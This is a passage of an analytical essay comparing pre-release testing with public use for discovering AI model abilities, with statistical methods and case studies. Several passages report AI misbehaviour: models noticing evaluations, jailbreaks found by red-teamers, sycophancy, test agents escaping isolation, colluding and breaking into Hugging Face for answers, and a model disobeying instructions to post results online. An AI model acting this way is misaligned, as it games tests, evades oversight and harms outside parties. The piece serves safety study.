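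The reasoning assumes only that the order of the queries is arbitrary. The last query showed something new if no earlier query was of the same kind, which makes it the only one of its kind in the collection. Because every query was equally likely to come last, the chance that the last one was new equals the proportion of queries that are the only one of their kind, *f*₁/*n*. In a large collection, one more query hardly changes the odds, so *f*₁/*n* also estimates the chance that the next query will show something new.

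Suppose that 10,000 test queries showed 50 kinds of ability exactly once each. The estimated share of further queries that would show an unseen kind is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. If the public's queries resembled the test queries, about 500,000 of the first day's 100 million would show something the testers had not seen. The estimate doesn't tell us how many unseen kinds those queries would involve, which might be a few hundred or many more, or whether any of them is dangerous.

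The weak point is the assumption that the public resembles the testers. If a test set has 100 variations on each of 100 known dangers, no kind appears only once, so the estimate of what remains unseen is zero. That may fairly predict what the same people would find if they wrote more tests in the same way, but it is useless for predicting what public use would reveal. Queries from a trial with real customers would give a better estimate. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, and add that such a trial still cannot account for changes in use over time.

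### When users copy one another

Both calculations treat queries as independent, but users copy prompts from the same videos and use the same apps, many of which wrap every request in one template. A million copies of a prompt still count as a million tries in the lottery case, but they are little more than one trial of whether that kind of prompt reveals a hidden ability.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula. If *n* observations come in clusters of size *k*, and the correlation between members of a cluster is ρ, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent observations. With clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.5, a day's 100 million queries are equivalent to about 200,000 independent ones. That is still 20 times the developer's 10,000, even if the test queries were all independent. Nobody knows the actual correlation, which must vary from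 one ability to another, so a raw count of queries exaggerates the public's advantage by an unknown amount.

Copying also distorts the Good–Turing estimate. A user who finds a new ability will probably try it again, and may post it online for thousands of others to try. The ability then no longer counts as seen only once, so the estimate of what remains unseen falls even though nobody has explored anything else. Counting abilities found by only one person, rather than those seen in only one query, removes part of this bias.

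Testers can also resemble one another. For Astra, OpenAI used four private red-teaming organisations that had worked on its earlier models. Working with OpenAI repeatedly lets them learn its rules and refine their attacks, but it could also give them similar habits and lead them to miss the same problems.

Tests before release are better than public use at revealing abilities that customers aren't allowed to use. OpenAI blocks ordinary customers from using Astra for the most dangerous kinds of hacking, such as large-scale automated searches for security flaws. Before release, the security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It failed against all the fully hardened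 targets.

### Short tests and artificial tasks

Testers can choose the right task and still miss an ability because of the conditions of the test. They often have little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and had high-volume access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. Private red-teamers had a little over a month with GPT-5.6. Customers may use a released model for years and learn from one another.

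Cost also makes test tasks smaller than real ones. To judge whether Astra could help build its successors, OpenAI had it improve the training of a small language model on a single chip. Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI acknowledges that this test cannot show whether Astra could design and operate a full-scale training run. In a second test, Astra had five hours to turn a raw model into a useful one, half the limit in the original version of the benchmark, so it would have failed even if it could have done the task in eight.

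Models can increasingly tell a test from real use. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure rose to 50.6%. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it observed was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

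### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Developers can improve on the rule of three. A test that records only whether a behavior occurred wastes information, because some of the queries that didn't produce it came much closer than others. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found a way to use those near misses.

They start from what they call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that particular query shows the behaviour. A request for dangerous instructions may get a refusal 9,999 times and a useful answer once, which gives it an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Someone who tries it once will almost certainly record a refusal. The method then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. It has six steps:

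1. Choose a behaviour, and collect *m* test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability *p*, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the fraction of test queries that scored at least as high.
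5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the logarithm of the fraction on one axis and the score on the other: ln(fraction) = *a*ψ + *b*.
6. For a deployment of *n* queries, set the fraction to 1/*n* and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(*b* + ln *n*)/*a*. Then convert back with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.

A straight line in these units means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth strongest query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the strongest has 10⁻⁴. Going from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000 cuts the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern holds, the exponent is about 2.7 for the strongest of 10,000 queries and about 1.8 for the strongest of 100,000, which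 is a probability of roughly 1 in 60. Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly not have produced the behavior, but by this forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces it after a few dozen attempts.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models and the versions of those models from before safety training. Across all these settings, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, 86% were.

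The other forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The direction of the errors matters more for safety, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. This method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped distribution to all the scores and not just the highest, did so 72% of the time and by larger amounts.

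The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries would produce the harmful answer. That chance could be high even when any single query was unlikely to produce it. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence because that takes little compute, but a real attacker would accept any useful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the strongest request would succeed more than half the time.

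How much a developer can rely on this method depends mainly on how far the forecast extends beyond the test set. The experiments went at most three orders of magnitude beyond it, because checking a larger forecast would have required millions or billions of queries. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and then serves 100 million a day needs a forecast that spans five orders of magnitude for the first day alone. Jones and colleagues think the line could be extended further, but they have not shown it. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so an unusual test set can change its slope. Above all, the method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers. This assumption will often be wrong, because attackers adjust their requests after seeing what fails and ordinary users invent new uses.

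Given these limits, forecasting works better for a release that grows in steps than for one that opens to everybody at once. A developer could use its tests to forecast what will happen in a trial a hundred times larger, then use data from that trial to forecast the next expansion. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the developer keeps tracking the highest elicitation probability to judge how long a deployment can continue at low risk.

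### Automated testing on a large scale

The other way to improve tests is to run many more of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated red-teaming, the equivalent of about 80 years on a single NVIDIA A100 chip. The red-teaming searched for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules on many different requests without being redesigned for each.

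OpenAI used CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, to measure the severity of the best jailbreak it had found. With the protective software around the model blocking nothing, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly impaired its abilities. With the software active, Sol at first solved 10% of the tasks under the jailbreak, and it solved none after OpenAI strengthened the protections.

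AISI was testing the same safeguards and found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, such as the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and immediate feedback on which protection had stopped them. Even allowing for that, 700,000 computing hours of one kind of search had left weaknesses that a different group of people could find within hours. The computing time spent on a search is therefore a poor guide to how many of the possible attacks it covered.

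One measured portion of Astra's automated testing took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure excludes the attacking models' computation, so the total was larger, and comparing it with GPT-5.6's 700,000 would be misleading. A GPU-hour may also achieve more than it used to. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a model that the company trained to attack other models, on the grounds that existing red-teaming methods could not keep up. The searches on Astra found new jailbreaks, for which OpenAI added protections, while the four private organisations found none that met its criteria for severity. That result is better than GPT-5.6's, but the rule of three cannot turn it into a bound, because attackers base each attempt on the last one instead of sampling at random.

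All these searches were for jailbreaks, which a program can recognise by checking whether the model completed a forbidden task. Automated search needs a rule like this to tell success from failure, and nobody can write one for an ability no one has imagined. OpenAI has begun to work on this problem. It audited GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, without a fixed list, and found none. One of its tests for Astra includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real research projects without being told what to look for. Astra scored 78% on the whole test, but the test consists mainly of ordinary bugs. The six tasks also use faults that people had already found, so they can show that a model investigates well but not that it would notice something unprecedented.

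As for abilities, OpenAI calls its evaluations of GPT-5.6 "a lower bound for potential capabilities".

### Which surprises more testing can remove

More testing before release helps most with rare outcomes of familiar requests. If a developer can name the behaviour and write a program to detect it, they can run several million queries automatically, or use fewer to forecast how often it will occur. They can therefore learn before release that a model is likely to give out dangerous instructions once in a million ordinary requests. Testing can also reveal abilities that appear only with a good scaffold, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, provided the scaffold already exists and the testers use it.

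Abilities that nobody has named are harder to test for. A developer should discover them sooner by recruiting testers who come from more professions and speak more languages, and by giving them months instead of days. But the developer cannot tell when to stop, because every estimate of how many abilities remain undiscovered assumes that the testers' queries resemble the public's, and they may not.

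Some unexpected abilities depend on things that do not exist when a model is tested, such as products that software companies later build on it, new tools it is connected to, or a prompting technique that doubles its score. Another year of testing before release would help find these abilities only to the extent that the testers invented the same things themselves. Public use continues as new products, tools and techniques appear, so it can reveal such abilities soon after they become possible.

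Public use would reveal some behaviours too late, though. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the first successful case among 100 million queries would be the catastrophe itself, and nothing learned from later cases would justify the harm. Testing therefore has to find such behaviours before release, even though it is weakest where nobody knows what to look for.

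## What public use has revealed, and what was found without it

If the argument for early release is right, users should discover things about a model that its developer missed. We can check this against several cases since 2020, provided we ask the same questions about each. Was the ability or behaviour already in the model at release? Had the developer tested for it? Who noticed it, and how long after release? Would a larger test, or access for a small group, have been enough to find it? If 200 people could have found it, the developer did not need to release the model to everyone to learn about it.

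### Misuse of GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began to give outside developers access to GPT-3 to build into their own products. The company had prepared for influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion with misleading content, and for people writing malware with Codex, a related model for programming. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

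None of this involved a hidden ability. Anyone who had seen GPT-3 write an advertisement knew that it could write a dishonest one. OpenAI did not know what people would want from the model, and could not have learned this by testing it. The company had limited the length of GPT-3's output because it expected misuse to resemble past influence operations, in which people wrote long misleading articles by hand. After a trial with longer texts, it found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. It came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

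The report is good evidence for learning from use but weaker evidence for public release. Developers had to join a waiting list until shortly before OpenAI published the report in March 2022, so access was limited for most of the 21 months it describes. OpenAI could also count only the misuse it detected. Spam for diet pills is easy to recognise, but a competent influence operation tries to avoid detection, so the report cannot show that the misuse OpenAI had feared was rare.

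### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Automated tests of its behaviour looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that it felt slightly off, but they mostly meant its tone, and none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It weighed the testers' unease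 against the users' approval and decided to launch.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Public use revealed the fault in about three days, but the release also exposed a very large number of people to it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

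A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong result, because the test measured whether users approved of the answers. Approval was probably part of the cause, since the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A direct test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem, and OpenAI later decided to add one. It also planned an optional trial in which volunteers could comment before launch.

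OpenAI also learned from the episode that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. This change in use made an existing fault more dangerous. Testers could have checked before release whether the model gave bad personal advice, but they could not have measured how many people would come to rely on it.

### One expert and a flaw in Linux

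In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes trying o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, soon after its release in 2025. He had found a serious flaw by hand in ksmbd, a part of Linux that shares files over a network. The flaw was a "use-after-free", in which a program uses memory after giving it up, sometimes allowing an attacker to take over the machine. Heelan decided to see whether o3 could find it too.

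Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, explained what the program did and told it to look for flaws of this type. He sent the same request 100 times, without a scaffold or tools, and o3 found the flaw in 8 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 of 100, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. When Heelan enlarged the input to about 12,000 lines, o3 found the flaw only once in 100 runs. But while reading the output of the other runs, he came across a report of a similar flaw that he had not known about. It arises when two connections share a session and the first logs off, freeing memory that the second is still using. He also realised from the report that his proposed fix for the original flaw was inadequate.

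OpenAI tested o3's hacking ability before release, and its Safety Advisory Group judged the model to be below the company's "High" threshold in cybersecurity, according to the system card. Heelan's discovery does not prove that judgement wrong, because he had chosen the code and named the type of flaw, and he estimates that o3 produced about 50 useless reports for every useful one. However, someone who knew only that o3 was below the threshold would probably not have guessed that it could find an unknown flaw in Linux for a user who sent it some files and a prompt.

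Given his success rates, others could easily have missed this. At 8 successes in 100 runs, a tester needs 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 1 in 100, the tester needs about 300. People who tried the larger file once or twice would almost certainly have concluded that o3 could not do the task.

It is also not certain when the ability first appeared. By the rule of three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's zero successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, and the difference between 3 and 8 successes could easily be chance. Heelan regards o3 as a leap forward in reasoning about code, and it may have been, but an earlier model might also have produced such a report if asked several hundred times.

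Mass use played no part in Heelan's discovery. OpenAI could have hired him, or someone like him, to do the same work before release, and 200 queries is a small test. Public access helped because he already had suitable code and a known flaw to measure against, and was willing to read the output.

### Amateurs and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, many of them still open. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, began to list them on a website. AI models first helped by searching the literature. According to Scientific American, two mathematicians, one of them on leave to work for OpenAI, used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine of the problems. From October 2025 to early 2026, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly through such searches.

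Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, started giving GPT-5.2 batches of open problems in December 2025. They noticed that the model made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problems sound easier than they were. Price then pasted each solution into a new conversation and asked the model to check it, repeating this until an answer seemed correct.

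On Christmas morning they announced a solution to Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published an answer in 1977. By 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

Their most significant result came in April. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price, then 23, obtained it with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem concerns "primitive sets", collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős had defined a score for such sets and guessed what happens to the highest possible score as the numbers get larger. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis, had tried this one and got stuck. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, everyone who had worked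 on it began with the same steps. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related fields.

Price, an amateur, did not know any of this history and says he cannot verify the proofs he gets. Barreto, a student, saw that the answer was special and alerted experts. Lichtman says the model's proof was poorly written and an expert had to work out what it meant. So the discovery depended on Barreto and the experts as well as on Price.

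### A laboratory search of the same problems

Google DeepMind had tried the obvious alternative, which was to test a model on the whole list. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a run in early December 2025 in which Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, attempted all 700 problems then listed as open. An automatic checker reduced the answers to 212 that might be correct. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of these:

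| Outcome | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but on a misreading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 13 meaningful answers, 2 fully solved a problem and 3 solved part of one, apparently for the first time. The other 8 either matched or identified solutions already in the literature. The team's experts thought none of the 5 new results was worth a research paper on its own.

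A few problems allow a direct comparison between the laboratory and the public. Aletheia had already found the published answer to Problem 333 when Barreto and Price announced theirs. It had also found a counterexample for Problem 397 before users found the same one with GPT-5.2 Pro. Google DeepMind was still checking its results before publishing, so the public first learned of both from users. Problem 397 later turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

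Neither search found every solution. By the time the paper appeared at the end of January, other people had independently obtained 5 of Aletheia's 13 answers. Feng and colleagues also list the eight problems that, as far as anyone knew, language models had fully solved on their own. Aletheia alone had solved one of these, other people using AI had solved six, and both had solved the remaining one. Aletheia had attempted every problem listed as open, so it had missed the six that others solved over the next two months.

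The public did not necessarily search better. Many users had GPT-5.2 Pro, which may have been stronger on these problems than Gemini, and they could try a problem as often as they liked. Aletheia's checker also rejected 488 answers, some of which may have been correct. The two groups overlapped too, because Barreto also worked on the Google DeepMind paper. Even so, a systematic search by a well-funded laboratory found only part of what AI models could do on a fixed, public list of problems.

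A company can easily afford to run such a search. A second Google DeepMind team reported in May that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each. Finding people to check the results is harder. Feng and colleagues write that they could not have evaluated answers to all 700 problems, and the slowest step was finding out whether a solution already existed. On Bloom's website, amateurs and mathematicians as eminent as Tao did some of this work for free. The site also attracted papers of 100 to 200 pages, written and checked by AI, which Bloom expects nobody to read.

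According to The Decoder, Tao warned that unsolved Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty and that nobody ever seriously studied many of the easier ones. Solving one of those shows that a model can do competent work on a neglected question, which is useful but unlikely to surprise anyone who has seen its other mathematics. Solving the primitive-set problem is stronger evidence of an unexpected ability, because specialists had tried it.

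### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Models are sometimes less useful than their test scores suggest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers worked on large public software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

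The researchers measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so that a negative number means AI saved time. They also adjusted for the expected difficulty of the tasks. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists who forecast the result predicted 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

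Coding benchmarks and this trial measure different things. A benchmark task is usually self-contained and scored by a program. The projects in the trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards that the programmers knew well, so the tools could add less and had more chances to make mistakes. Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows down programmers in general, and they think better prompts or scaffolds might have sped up the work even in this setting.

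The programmers did not notice that the tools slowed them down, which is the important result for the release argument. They had all used the tools in their own work, yet on average they estimated that the tools had sped them up. A million users with the same illusion would also report improvements. The slowdown was found only because someone assigned the tasks at random and recorded the time, and a trial with 16 people needs only partial access.

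METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. The returning programmers were an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect. METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely to be larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people.

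Asking users for their own estimates avoids this problem but brings back the first one. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May reported a median threefold gain in speed and said AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. AI tools may well have become much more useful since early 2025, but we can't tell from either study by how much.

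### Abilities first seen inside laboratories

Until May 2026, most of the new solutions to Erdős problems had come from hobbyists and students using public models. This surprised Bloom, since the laboratories had stronger models of their own. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. The model used tools from algebraic number theory to find a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about the problem, which mathematicians had generally believed. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that no previous AI proof had "come close". Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances on 1 August, from the still unreleased GPT-6 Astra.

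In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. OpenAI cautioned, according to TNW, that results without such a check could contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives some idea of what the release added. In August the organisation, which tracks AI progress, had asked Bloom to pick the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems still open, and it turned them into 68 statements in Lean. By 29 October, people or models had settled 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's release. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

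Users could not have found these abilities because they did not have the models, so the move from hobbyists to laboratories in 2026 is poor evidence about who searches better. It shows that a developer can discover a remarkable ability without a million users, at least in mathematics, where the open questions are public and a computer can check many of the answers. Public activity may still have guided the search. Lichtman told Quanta that the laboratories realised they could use Bloom's list as a benchmark, and by then amateurs had drawn much attention to it.

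Hacking is another field in which developers know what to look for. Under OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In August 2026, before any customer could use Astra, OpenAI said the model might have reached this level. OpenAI was testing whether Astra still needed any human guidance, whereas in 2025 an outside expert had guided o3 and published what he found.

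The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during testing rather than public use. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and of a more capable unreleased model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were trying to understand how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

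OpenAI had set out to learn how well its models could hack. It also learned that hundreds of agents would cooperate without permission and attack a real company to do better on a test. Ordinary users would have been unlikely to discover this, since they did not have these versions and few of them run a thousand agents at once. But the incident was only a partial success for laboratory testing, because Hugging Face, as the victim, noticed the attack first. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July.

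### What the cases have in common

The table gives the answers for the main cases. In each one, the model already had the ability or behaviour when the described use or test began.

| Case | Tested for beforehand? | Who noticed | How long it took | Would less than public release have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected misuse of GPT-3 | OpenAI had prepared for other kinds | OpenAI's staff | Up to 21 months | Yes, access was mostly by waiting list |
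| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | No | Users and OpenAI's staff | About 3 days | Probably, with a direct test |
| Linux flaw found with o3 | Hacking in general | One expert user | Weeks | Yes, with the right expert |
| Primitive-set problem | Unknown | An amateur, then experts | Months at most | Perhaps, with a full search and enough people to check it |
| Programmers slowed by AI | Only through benchmarks | METR's researchers | Months | Yes, the trial had 16 participants |
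| Unit distance problem | OpenAI was looking for such results | OpenAI | Before release | Yes |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hacking, but not cooperation between agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About a week | Yes, though not safely |

The last column looks worse for public release than it should, because it is easier to fill in with hindsight. Once we know that an expert in Linux security found something with 200 queries, it is obvious that OpenAI could have given such an expert early access. A developer might well have thought of that in advance, but it would have had no particular reason to invite Price. He and Barreto started with a free version of ChatGPT, and an AI researcher gave them better subscriptions only after they had attracted attention. Public access let them select themselves, which is its most distinctive advantage in these cases. A developer with a bigger list of testers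 would get only part of that advantage.

### How the record is selected

As Tao warned, successes spread widely while people seldom publish negative results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of attempts at Erdős problems in which AI models succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. Heelan reported his failed runs, but nobody knows how many other people asked o3 to find flaws in their own code and got nothing. Without a record of the failed attempts, we can say that users discover abilities but not how efficiently they do it.

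Publication also affects what share of discoveries users and laboratories appear to have made. Suppose users find 20 abilities in a model and its developer finds 80. If users publish half of their discoveries and the developer publishes one in twenty, the public record will contain 10 discoveries by users and 4 by the developer. A reader would conclude that users had found most of the abilities, although the developer had found four times as many. In a field like fraud, where users don't publish their discoveries, the public record could instead understate the users' share.

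Developers also choose what to announce. The internal model that solved the unit distance problem had disobeyed an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and hacked its way onto the internet to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the model's proof. A list of laboratory discoveries compiled in June would have omitted the misbehaviour.

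A less obvious bias is that a collection of faults found after release will make testing look worse than it is, however carefully someone verifies each case. When testers find a fault and the developer fixes it before release, there is usually no incident to write about. The GPT-4o update is famous because the checks failed, but an update that OpenAI corrected or abandoned after a good test would leave little public trace.

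These biases affect some conclusions more than others. One sound example is enough to show that something can happen. Heelan's flaw and Price's proof therefore show that outsiders can find abilities with public models, and the GPT-4o update shows that a developer can miss a fault that users soon notice. The unit distance proof shows that a laboratory can find an important ability by itself. The cases cannot show how often each of these happens, or how long a developer would have taken to find what a user found first.

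A better record would use a list of tasks fixed before anyone knew the results, and would count failures as well as successes. Epoch AI's list of 68 statements comes close. Each model gets one official attempt at every statement, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and Epoch AI separately records solutions that other people find by any method. The list includes the 51 statements that were still open at the end of October, which a collection of striking discoveries would leave out. To compare public use with laboratory testing, the public and the laboratories would also need to use the same model, and developers have so far not released their strongest mathematical models.

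## How findings from use reach those who can act

Mathematicians heard of Liam Price's proof for the primitive-set problem because Kevin Barreto alerted them. Most people who stumble on a new AI ability have no friend who can do this. Someone has to notice or report the discovery, someone competent has to check it, and the result has to reach someone who can respond, who might work for the developer, a company that needs to defend itself, or a government. The case for early release depends on all of this happening, but the channels for each step are mostly only a few years old.

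### Anthropic's Clio

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep a record of what users ask. For a long time it could make little use of that record, because staff cannot read millions of messages a day and users would object if they tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic has its model Claude do the reading instead. Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", works in five stages:

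1. **Extracting facets.** For each conversation, a model answers short questions, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. A program records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
2. **Clustering.** Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, *k*-means, then sorts the conversations into groups.
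3. **Describing the clusters.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. **Building a hierarchy.** Clio arranges the thousands of groups under broader headings, so that "writing assistance" might contain "assistance writing a dark comedy".
5. **Exploration.** Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the groups by language, growth or how often Claude refused, and look into anything strange.

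To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any remaining summary that contains private information. When Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since examined how someone might still extract private information from Clio's output. If customers come to distrust this kind of analysis, they have a reason to withhold their data from the developer, which then learns nothing from them.

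The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known subjects. It identified the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

Clio's minimum group size hides rare discoveries along with personal details. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of such a minimum. In a sample of a million conversations, a pattern would then have to occur at least once in 20,000 to show up. A once-in-a-million behaviour would appear about once, and Clio would discard it. Anthropic could analyse more conversations, since a run on 100,000 cost $48.81. At that price, a run on 100 million would cost about $49,000 and include about 100 cases of the behaviour. But Clio would still have to put those cases in the same group, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can group rare subjects badly.

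When Anthropic looks for abuse, it drops the minimum size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which the company banned.

Anthropic has also used Clio as the release argument recommends. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer's desktop. The company had red-teamed the model but did not think it could anticipate every risk, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude used a computer. Anthropic says this helped it improve its safety measures and act against some accounts. It doesn't name any ability or danger that it first learned of this way, so outsiders can't judge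 how much the exercise found.

### What usage studies and complaints reveal

The same analysis can produce a usage study for the public. In a sample of a million conversations with users of Claude's free and Pro versions, more than 10% were about building web and mobile applications, and smaller groups used Claude to run role-playing games or to model traffic. Such studies are good evidence about the adoption gap, because they show what people use a model for. They are weaker evidence about abilities, because Clio analyses only the conversation. A usage study would not have revealed that AI was slowing down METR's programmers. Tamkin and colleagues add that developers have a commercial reason to keep usage data private, since competitors could use it to learn about their customers.

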